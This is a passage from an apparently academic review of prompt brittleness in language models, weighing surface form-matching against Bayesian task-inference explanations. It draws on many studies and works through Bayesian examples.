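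The high scores with antonyms are weaker evidence than they appear. One antonym version reads "X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y", which means roughly that X is associated with Y. Other versions, such as "rarely connects to", do reverse the meaning. But "Paris rarely connects to" has no correct ending, and training had prepared the model to give only "France".

The models scored low on random words, so they did not rely on grammar alone. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.10 on a paraphrase that kept the meaning but broke the pattern, and by 0.81 on nonsense that kept the pattern. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 0.40 on the paraphrase, so larger models seem to depend less on familiar sentence structure, at least when the topic stays the same.

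### Models already in use

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning collection. Because they could not see which templates went with which topics in each model's training, they called a template in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and cross-domain if it did not. With synonyms, GPT-4o scored 0.69 in-domain and 0.36 cross-domain when judging the sentiment of tweets, and 0.44 and 0.21 when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both conditions on the tweets, and 0.84 and 0.81 on the other task. Shaib and colleagues think Maverick had probably memorised the answers.

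These results are much less informative than the controlled ones. A close copy of a prompt that worked will usually do better than a close copy of one that failed, so sorting the prompts this way would produce a gap even if grammar played no part. The samples also seem tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on the tweets are all multiples of one eighth. Shaib and colleagues call the findings on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they do not know whether either model trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models. They also found that adding a template from an unrelated domain can change whether a model refuses a harmful request.

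Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that newer models also respond to surface cues. When a user asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When given a few sentences about what to do in different kinds of weather, GPT-5.1 wrote a computer program, apparently because each sentence began with "if".

Murray and colleagues trace such habits to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The developers of the open model Tülu 3 have released its training data, so Murray and colleagues could link several of its failures to such patterns.

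An automated search found these cases by repeatedly generating prompts and keeping the ones that produced the worst responses, so they don't show how often users run into such failures. When Murray and colleagues reworded each of the 45 most effective prompts from each search 20 times, the failure rates fell only slightly. A model can evidently depend on surface features of its training data and still respond consistently to small changes of wording, as long as those changes leave the relevant feature in place.

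### Do familiar prompts work better?

If models match familiar text, prompts that resemble their training data should get better results. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, looked for 108 prompts about the topic of a news story in the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta. Only nine of the prompts appeared there word for word. They therefore measured familiarity indirectly, by the perplexity of each prompt:

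perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. The lower the perplexity, the more predictable the text is to the model.

On the news task, the largest OPT model scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the news prompts, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more predictable prompts tended to score higher. However, the correlation was only −0.04 for judging whether sentences were grammatical, and it was slightly positive (0.14) for film reviews. The two news prompts also differ in meaning, because the first could be read as a question about what happened rather than a request for a category.

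Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) controlled the wording more tightly in *The language of prompting* and found no consistent link between a prompt's perplexity and the model's accuracy. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one feature at a time, such as the tense or a single noun, and tested five models on six datasets. The rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.59 to 0.49 across models and datasets. Common words did not reliably help either. An instruction-tuned version of OPT averaged 88.8% on film reviews when the prompts used the word "review" and 92.9% when they used "appraisal", although most of the relevant prompts in its training data contained "review".

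The two studies' results differ even for the same model and dataset. For the 30-billion-parameter OPT on the IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.22 in Gonen and colleagues' study and −0.37 in Leidinger and colleagues'. Each figure goes against its own study's general conclusion. The correlation probably depends a good deal on which prompts the researchers try.

A comparison with web text also failed to support form-matching. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) applied 26 types of paraphrase to the instructions for 120 tasks. For each version, they found the most similar passage in FineWeb, a collection of 350 billion tokens of web text, and checked whether paraphrasing had brought the instruction closer to its nearest match. The paraphrases that worked best were generally no closer than the originals. This is only mild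 evidence, because FineWeb is a substitute for the models' own training data and few of the instructions had a close match in it.

### Rare words

Perplexity reflects grammar and content as well as vocabulary, so it helps to vary word frequency separately. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school maths problems in more common and less common words, then kept 738 pairs that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. The more common wording raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 63.55% to 71.54% and Llama 3.3's from 80.49% to 88.75%. On commonsense questions, the gain was about two percentage points.

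Form-matching predicts this effect, but GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use words that were both rarer and more complex, so people might have found those versions harder too. It is also surprising that no model solved a problem written in rare words but failed the version in common ones, since rewording usually corrects some answers as well as making others wrong.

Lu and colleagues also report that common wording improved translation into nearly all of the 100 languages they tried. But they compared the results with reference translations of the original sentences, so a faithful translation of an unusual synonym would have scored lower.

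White and Arase (2026) found a much smaller effect of rarity. Their benchmark, *FreqBLiMP*, consists of pairs of sentences such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In seven base models, replacing common words with very rare ones made the sentences far less probable but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy fell most where the model had to know something about a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive form. It held steady or rose slightly where word endings were enough to identify the grammatical sentence, as with "dealerships".

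This fits the task-inference prediction that rarity should do no harm in itself, and that performance suffers when the model lacks information it needs. But the test would largely miss a general penalty for unfamiliar text, because the two sentences in a pair usually contain almost the same words and the penalty mostly cancels out. It would not cancel out if the model had to answer a question.

### Probable answers and common tasks

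The wording of a prompt is only one thing that may be familiar to a model. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the probability of the input from the probability of the correct output and the frequency of the task. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same for both.

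They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one message fits a given piece of ciphertext, so the likelihood, P(input | output), should determine the answer. But a model estimates the likelihood imperfectly, and when several messages seem possible, it favours those that are more probable in general. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names that people "chanted" as one about names that they "changed".

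The frequency of the task mattered at least as much. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly when the cipher moved letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts online, but less than 3% with any other shift. Rewording a prompt most directly changes the probability of the input, which had little or no effect on most tasks. The main exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, which a model can do only if the person appeared in its training data. These experiments are therefore better evidence that training statistics affect what models can do than that those statistics cause prompt brittleness. Rewording might still have a large effect if it made a common task look like a rare one.

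Training in reasoning has reduced these effects since GPT-4. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave some of the same tests to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks at first, but did better on the common ones when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

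On two of the rare tasks, o1 also used far more reasoning tokens than on the common versions, although its accuracy was nearly the same. An unfamiliar task may therefore be harder for a strong model even if the model makes no more mistakes. Stable scores near the ceiling, such as GPT-5's on the law school test, cannot rule this out.

### Which changes of wording matter most

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared the effects of changing vocabulary and changing grammar on 23 models. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while restructuring the sentences lowered it by 1.64. Newer models showed the same pattern. GPT-5-mini, for example, lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with restructured sentences. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract knowledge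 of language.

Their own example suggests another explanation, which is that the rewording may have made the names of theories unrecognisable. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and one of the wrong answers, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might not recognise the new names either. The gap was much smaller on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer's wording in the passage stayed the same. The models' exact-match scores on it fell by an average of about 4.2 points with new vocabulary and 2.7 with new grammar.

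Paraphrasing a public benchmark can also lower a model's score by removing the advantage of having seen the original questions in training, even if the model has no trouble with the new wording. This may partly explain why two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025). Some paraphrases also turned wrong answers into right ones.

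When researchers reword the instructions and leave the questions alone, changes of vocabulary no longer have a clearly larger effect than other changes. Wahle and colleagues found a median gain of 1.26% from changing vocabulary and 1.19% from changing grammar, a difference too small to rank the two. Changing the form of words, such as replacing one modal verb with another, improved summarisation by 23.6% in one large model, Command R+, but worsened it by 16.4% in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.

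Leidinger and colleagues likewise found that OPT's accuracy on film reviews fell by 17 points when "might" replaced "must". But "Must you find this movie review positive?" and "Might you find this movie review positive?" mean different things, and neither is a normal way to ask. Some vocabulary changes that helped also added information. In an example from Wahle and colleagues, the original instruction was to determine how people feel about a text, and the reworded one listed the options as positive, negative and neutral.

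Very small edits usually have little effect on average. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits, reports that typing errors lowered ARC-Challenge scores by 2.30 points, easily confused words by 0.85 and extra spaces by 0.34. Larger changes are hard to classify as helpful or harmful. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six kinds of variation in prompts for models that judge other models' work, including the role the prompt assigned and how it specified the output. None consistently increased agreement between judges.

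In the biggest comparison, changing vocabulary has the largest effect, but it is also more likely than changing grammar to alter the meaning. This result therefore supports the pragmatic account about as well as it supports form-matching.

### When a pattern is also evidence

Even clear proof that a model uses sentence structure would not show that it is wrong to do so. The definition of a spurious link that Shaib and colleagues use does not require the link to mislead. By Bayes' rule,

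P(τ | d) / P(τ) = P(d | τ) / P(d),

so a template that meets their condition also makes its domain more likely, which is the starting point for mathematical models of task inference.

This problem is acute in the controlled study because the wording was so vague that often only the template indicated which kind of fact a sentence called for. A sentence about Catalonia might need the country it belongs to or the kind of place it is. Shaib and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model the template for kinds of things, "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", and it wrote "province". They marked this wrong because they expected "Spain". But "its corresponding Spain" is not good English, and "province" is a sensible answer to the question this template had represented throughout training.

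Other answers were simply wrong. With the same template, the model wrote "river" for Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department. But some of the drop in accuracy probably came from the model drawing a reasonable conclusion about the task from the only evidence it had.

A fairer test would state the task plainly and surround it with a pattern that suggests a different response. Following the pattern would then be a mistake on any of the accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5's answer about 5+8, from the study by Murray and colleagues, is close to such a case. The question was clear, but the model rejected a correct sum and then offered the same sum as the correction, which no reasonable guess about the user's purpose could justify.

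## Mathematical models: the prompt as evidence about which task is meant

A sentence pattern or layout that occurs more often with one task than with others is evidence about the task. Bayes' rule determines how much weight to give that evidence, and several groups have used it to formalize the task-inference account. Their models make some testable predictions, but they also make it hard to distinguish task inference from form-matching.

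### Averaging over possible tasks

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, P(task), the probability of each task before the prompt arrives. The likelihood, P(prompt | task), is the probability that someone who wanted a given task done would write this prompt. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each task in the light of the prompt:

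P(task | prompt) = P(prompt | task) × P(task) / Σ P(prompt | task′) × P(task′),

where the sum runs over all the tasks.

The prompt usually leaves some doubt about which task is meant. According to *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026), a system with only partial information about the task must then average over the tasks consistent with the prompt. Given the prompt, the joint probability of an output and a task is P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt). Summing this over tasks gives the task-inference account's average, which weights each task by its posterior probability.

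Suppose a prompt contains a film review and there are two possible tasks. "Label the sentiment" has a prior of 0.2 and "continue the text" has 0.8, because most text in a training collection simply carries on. Wording A clearly asks for a label, and its likelihoods are 0.03 under labelling and 0.001 under continuing. Wording B only hints at a label, and its likelihoods are 0.006 and 0.004. (All these numbers are invented.) The posteriors for labelling are

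A: (0.03 × 0.2) / (0.03 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8) = 0.88

B: (0.006 × 0.2) / (0.006 × 0.2 + 0.004 × 0.8) = 0.27.

If the model is right 95% of the time when labelling and 50% otherwise, its expected accuracy is 90% with wording A and 62% with wording B. Its ability to label reviews is the same in both cases, so the whole gap comes from uncertainty about the task.

Now add demonstrations, each of which is five times as probable under labelling as under continuing. It is easiest to follow the odds, the probability of labelling divided by the probability of continuing, because every independent piece of evidence simply multiplies them:

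posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the wording × ratio for each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Posterior for labelling, A | Posterior for labelling, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 89.7% | 62.3% | 27.4 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 93.8% | 79.3% | 14.5 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 94.8% | 90.7% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 0.9 |

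Three demonstrations reduce the gap to about one point, which resembles the drop in variance that Pecher and colleagues saw when they added demonstrations to minimal prompts.

A wording affects the posterior only through the ratio of its likelihoods under the two tasks. Wording A is 30 times as probable under labelling as under continuing, and wording B is 1.5 times as probable. If wording B were a hundred times rarer under both tasks, the posterior probability of labelling given B would still be 0.27. Task inference therefore implies that rare phrasing should do no harm in itself.

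### How ordinary text could teach a model to infer tasks

Xie and colleagues showed how training on ordinary text could have a similar effect on a language model as if it had been given a list of tasks with priors. In their mathematical model, a latent concept governs each document from beginning to end. The concept behind a short biography, for example, determines which facts appear and in what order. A language model that can infer the concept from the first few sentences will predict the rest better, so training rewards this inference.

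The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates a sequence by moving at random from one hidden state to another. Each state produces words with its own probabilities. In a biography, the states might stand for a name, a nationality and an occupation. Different documents have different concepts, so the training text as a whole is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

A prompt made of demonstrations differs from all of these documents. A biography usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, but a list of demonstrations jumps from one person's nationality to the next person's name. "Mahatma Gandhi" is a very improbable continuation of "Albert Einstein was German", even for a model that has inferred the right concept. These jumps add noise to the inference. The delimiter, the mark between demonstrations, can also add noise if it is more common with some other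 concept.

To find out when the right concept still wins, Xie and colleagues compare the intended concept θ* with a rival θ:

r(θ) = (1/n) × log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)],

where n is the number of demonstrations. The rival's weight is proportional to exp(n × r(θ)), so if r(θ) settles at a negative value, the weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. They proved that the model's most probable answer approaches the best possible one if, for every rival,

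Σ KL(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter).

The left side is the signal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the two concepts' predictions for a token in the demonstration. These divergences are summed over the demonstration's tokens, so longer demonstrations provide more signal. The right side is the noise from the delimiter and from starting each demonstration abruptly.

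The delimiter's share includes the term 2 × log(c₂/c₁), where c₂ is the delimiter's highest possible probability under a rival concept and c₁ is its lowest possible probability under the intended one. If c₂ is ten times c₁, this term is about 4.6, and every demonstration needs that much more signal to meet the condition. Punctuation can therefore matter to an ideal Bayesian reader. However, the theorem describes what happens as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, and it assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, so we can't use it to calculate how many points a colon should lower accuracy by in a prompt with five demonstrations.

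Xie and colleagues tested the idea on GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Small networks trained on it learned to use demonstrations, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept, when their transitions were random, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

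GINC also reproduced two oddities of real models. Xie and colleagues tested a four-layer Transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all current language models) on ten sets of four demonstrations, each in all 24 possible orders. Its accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set. In a version of the dataset with more predictable transitions, one or a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, though accuracy could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural layout of the prompt at first lowers accuracy more than the demonstrations raise it. This may also explain why the base LLaMA-3.2 model became less accurate on film reviews when Pecher and colleagues added demonstrations.

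The order effect supports the theory less than it seems to. The proof treats demonstrations as nearly separate pieces of evidence, so it doesn't explain why their order matters so much. The four-layer Transformer was also the weakest network in the study. With 64 of the longest demonstrations, it scored 60%, compared with 81% for a 12-layer Transformer and 96% for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time. The sensitivity to order may have come from imperfect learning. If so, the dataset reproduces brittleness but doesn't show that Bayesian inference causes it.

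### How fast demonstrations should outweigh the wording

The theory by Xie and colleagues covers demonstrations but not instructions. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, added instructions and proved that, once there are enough demonstrations, exchanging one instruction for another changes the probability of an answer by at most

2β × exp(−αN),

where N is the number of demonstrations. The rate α depends on how well a demonstration separates the intended task from its closest rival, and β covers fixed influences such as the prior. The result holds even if the instruction is missing or consistently wrong, for example when a minus sign appears in every demonstration of addition.

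This bound applies to an ideal Bayesian predictor. For a trained model, Tong and colleagues add a second term for the average difference between the model and that ideal, and the theory does not imply that this term shrinks with more demonstrations. Brittleness that persists after many demonstrations would therefore suggest that the model has learned the wrong probabilities.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, make a similar division for models that predict numbers:

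average squared error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the difference between the trained model and the best possible predictor, while the posterior variance is the uncertainty that the prompt leaves even for that predictor. They proved that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. If the inputs differ from those in training, their upper bound on the Bayes gap rises in proportion to the size of the shift, while the posterior variance depends only on the new inputs. But they proved this for a simplified Transformer that gives every example equal weight and so can't respond to the order of its examples. The theorem therefore doesn't cover sensitivity to example order, one of the best-known forms of brittleness.

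The rate α is the most useful part of the theory for someone writing prompts, because it depends on the choice of demonstrations. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the task might be to name the capital or the largest city, which differ for the United States. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals. Tong and colleagues compared ambiguous and informative demonstrations on a task that matched countries with sports. Replacing eight ambiguous demonstrations with eight informative ones raised accuracy from 20% to 60% for Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 16% to 56% for a smaller Qwen3 model. The informative demonstrations may also have contained answers more like those the test expected, which could account for some of the gain.

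If the training text never paired an unusual phrase with the intended task, the phrase's likelihood under that task is zero. By Bayes' rule, the task's posterior probability is then also zero, however many demonstrations the prompt includes. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, by the same team (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), gives the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers". The speaker means "reply", but a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change.

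Their solution is to extend the likelihood smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, using the lists of numbers by which a network represents tokens. The error is then roughly

β × exp(−αN + L × distance),

where the distance is between the two instructions and L measures how steeply the evidence can change on the way from one to the other. A single odd instruction has a fixed cost, which enough demonstrations can outweigh. Repeating it in every demonstration adds nothing to that cost, because the copies are not independent. If every demonstration has a different odd instruction, however, the costs add up and may cancel the benefit of extra demonstrations. The weakness of this solution is that the training text doesn't determine how the likelihood extends to phrases that never occurred with the task. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume it, and how a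 model responds to unfamiliar wording is exactly what a theory of brittleness has to explain.

They tested these predictions by giving Qwen3-235B between 1 and 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. When every demonstration used a plus sign, the probability of the right answer barely changed as demonstrations were added. When a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign, the probability changed a lot at first, then steadied as the model picked up the new convention. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probability kept fluctuating even with many demonstrations. These results fit the theory, but the test used one fixed question, and replacing a plus sign with a division sign changes the problem's meaning as well as its wording.

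The format study by Sclar and colleagues fits less well. If repeating a layout adds no evidence, the layout's influence should have faded as demonstrations were added, but for the largest LLaMA-2 model it did not. Either five demonstrations were too few, or the model treated each copy as new evidence. If each copy doubled the odds of the wrong task, five copies would multiply them by 32.

### Testing a basic rule of Bayesian prediction

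Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a rule that any Bayesian predictor must obey, whatever its prior. They considered exchangeable data, such as repeated tosses of one coin, where rearranging the results leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged.

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti links exchangeability to latent tasks. Under mild conditions, a predictor treats its data as exchangeable if and only if its predictions are an average over the possible values of some latent quantity, such as the coin's bias, and the results are independent once that quantity is fixed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the theorem to justify describing prompts in terms of latent tasks, and stresses that exchangeability is an assumption about the data, not the network.

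The rule follows in one step. If order carries no information, the next toss and the kth toss from now are interchangeable, so the results so far must give the same prediction for both:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ).

To test the martingale property, a researcher shows the model 50 real coin tosses and has it generate more, each based on all the tosses before it. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the predicted chance of heads, averaged over many such continuations, should stay where it was after the fiftieth toss.

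Falck and colleagues compared each language model's continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, GPT-3 at 2.7 billion and 170 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

| Data | Real examples | Invented examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | 50 | 25 | Most models stayed within the expected range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
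| The same | 50 | 100 | Deviations were more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated |
| Patient records in words, giving a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated |

They also checked whether the models became more certain at the Bayesian rate as the number of real tosses grew. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The large GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

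Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. But small errors at each step can build up over a long continuation. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. To limit this problem, they kept the continuations short and removed outliers, and the deviations on the bell-curve data are too large to dismiss as accumulated error.

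A more serious limitation is that the test only rules out Bayesian predictors that treat the data as exchangeable. Order matters a great deal in most text, and in the mixture of hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues studied, it matters even when the concept is known. A perfect Bayesian predictor trained on such text could fail the test because it had learned to expect patterns in sequences, including sequences of coin tosses. The results are still evidence against the simpler account in which a model treats demonstrations as independent clues to a task, and the arithmetic in the film-review example depends on that account.

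Later evidence suggests that the failures are partly temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They instructed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn separately from the model largely removed the drift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it, and a model that had begun to copy its earlier answers would also look stable. In ordinary use, a model answers only once, so it never reaches the stable stage.

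A Bayesian should respond to order when it carries information and ignore it otherwise. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers put each participant's earlier trials in 50 random orders. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, so the order of trials carried no information, and changing it hardly affected the models' predictions. In another, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on their previous answer, so the order did carry information. Reordering those trials changed the predictions. Models can evidently learn when order matters, but these were fine-tuned on people's choices, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model would do the same.

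### A two-concept model of changing behaviour

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian formula to the behaviour of a language model. One of their tasks gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 sentences of financial news to label as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations used the labels in the wrong senses. The model had to give up the usual meanings and adopt new ones. There are thus two concepts, the usual labels and the switched ones, and the formula for the odds of the switched labels is

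log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m.

The constant b, the log of the prior odds, is negative because the usual meanings are far more common. N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets the strength of their evidence, and α makes each new demonstration count for less than the one before. The last term represents activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity, here with strength m. On this view, steering changes the prior rather than supplying evidence as demonstrations do.

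Suppose there is no steering and, again using invented values, b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. With 16 demonstrations, the log odds are −2 and the model uses the switched labels 12% of the time. With 36, the two concepts are equally likely, and with 64, the model uses the switched labels 88% of the time. Behaviour hardly changes at first, then changes quickly, then levels off, an S-shaped pattern that the real model also showed.

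Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. On five sets of questions about personality and outlook, where the demonstrations contained the answers a psychopath or a moral nihilist might give, the average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was r = 0.98. On the switched labels it was 0.96. The formula did as well, or nearly as well, on models from Google and Alibaba and on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

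These correlations, though impressive, are a weak test of Bayesian inference. The predictions were for other strengths of steering on the same questions, so the formula mostly had to interpolate on a smooth surface, and other S-shaped formulas might have done as well. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 100 random sets of demonstrations, which hides variation between individual prompts. The constant α also departs from the ideal, because a Bayesian who regarded the demonstrations as independent would give each one the same weight. The researchers added the discount because earlier studies had found that models learn more slowly than such a Bayesian would.

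They did not reword the prompts, so the study has no direct evidence about brittleness, but the formula implies how rewording would affect the answers. Suppose a rewording raises b from −6 to −5. With no demonstrations, the share of switched labels would be below 1% under both wordings. With 30 demonstrations, it would be 37% under the original wording and 62% under the new one, and with 100 it would be 98% and 99%. When the prior is strongly against the intended task, demonstrations should therefore make the model more sensitive to wording before they make it less so. This could help explain why five demonstrations did not reduce the spread in the format study.

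Such a formula is much harder to write down for ordinary text. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) tracked how a model's ratings of a story's happiness or sadness changed after each sentence. The ratings moved sensibly with the plot, but the researchers did not model the evidence directly because it varies so much from one text to another. Instructions pose the same problem. Each demonstration of switched labels provides roughly the same kind of evidence, but nobody knows how likely the question "What is this piece of news regarding?" would be under every task a model might consider.

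### What the model achieves and how it works

A Bayesian formula may describe a model's answers accurately without describing how the model produces them. Cognitive scientists distinguish computational explanations, which describe the problem a system solves and the best solution to that problem, from mechanistic ones, which describe the system's parts and the steps it carries out.

The training objective gives good reason to expect language models to be roughly Bayesian at the computational level. Training reduces the average of −log P(next token), and if text comes from a mixture of latent tasks, the predictor that minimizes this quantity averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's posterior probability. This is true whatever happens inside the network. But it applies only to the best predictor on text like the training data, so it is little guide to how models handle prompts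 unlike anything in that data, where brittleness is most likely.

Some theory does concern the mechanism. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a Transformer whose internal activity is organised in a certain way needs only two more blocks of computation to approximate the Bayesian average. But a network that can do a calculation may not learn to do it in training. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* suggests which components of real models might accumulate the evidence.

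Behaviour alone can't show what a model has inferred. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had versions of Google's Gemma 2 recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The models had to infer from the user's choices how much price, duration, departure time and stops mattered. Before any training on the task, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, no more than chance. Training on the user's actual choices raised this to 69%, and training on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. The internal activity of the model trained on actual choices contained more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected, so it had partly inferred those preferences but not made full use of them. A similar failure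 could explain some brittleness, since a model might identify the task under two wordings of a prompt but act on it under only one.

Researchers can still learn from a Bayesian model that fits only roughly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that knowing where a system departs from the ideal can be valuable. For brittleness, the ideal would show how much a change of wording should matter, and any larger effect would need another explanation.

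### When form-matching is task inference

The main difficulty for the task-inference account is that its likelihood, P(prompt | task), covers everything in the prompt. A model learns this likelihood from text in which headings, colons and sentence shapes vary with the task, just as words do. In a blog post explaining Xie and colleagues' theory, the Stanford AI Lab says that the concept "news topics" includes the format of news articles. On this definition, responding to format is part of inferring the concept.

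*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) builds this into its formula. It assumes that a model picks out a "key", such as a particular word or structure, and uses it to retrieve a task. The prediction is then an average over pairs of keys and tasks:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(key, task | prompt) × P(output | prompt, key, task).

This could serve as a description of form-matching, yet mathematically it is task inference with an extra latent variable.

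Form-matching may therefore be task inference with a badly fitted likelihood. Suppose an instruction is 100 times as probable under labelling as under continuing. With the prior odds of 1 to 4 from the film-review example, the posterior odds are 25 to 1, so labelling has a probability of 96%. Suppose the prompt also contains a colon that tells a reader nothing about the task. If that layout happened to be rare in the training examples of labelling, the model might treat it as evidence of 100 to 1 against labelling. The odds would then be 1 to 4, and the probability would fall to 20%. This could be described either as matching a surface pattern or as reasoning correctly from a false estimate, and both descriptions would agree about what had happened.

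The two accounts still differ if task inference means inference with a reasonably accurate likelihood. With such a likelihood, a clear instruction counts for much more than a layout that merely tends to accompany some other task, and a feature of the prompt that is equally rare under every task has no effect on which task is inferred.

The kind of mistake also helps show whether a wording made the model infer the wrong task. If it did, the answer should be a reasonable response to that other task, as "Province" was in the study by Shaib and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5's reply about 5+8 was not a reasonable response to any recognisable task, so a posterior over tasks does little to explain it.

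A Bayesian account can fit any result unless it limits the tasks or requires the same likelihoods to hold from one prompt to another. For any language model and any collection of prompts, one can define a separate "task" for each possible answer, which consists of giving that answer, and set the task's posterior equal to the probability that the model gives to the answer. The average over tasks then reproduces the model's behaviour exactly, however erratic it is, and one can always find a prior and likelihoods that give those posteriors.

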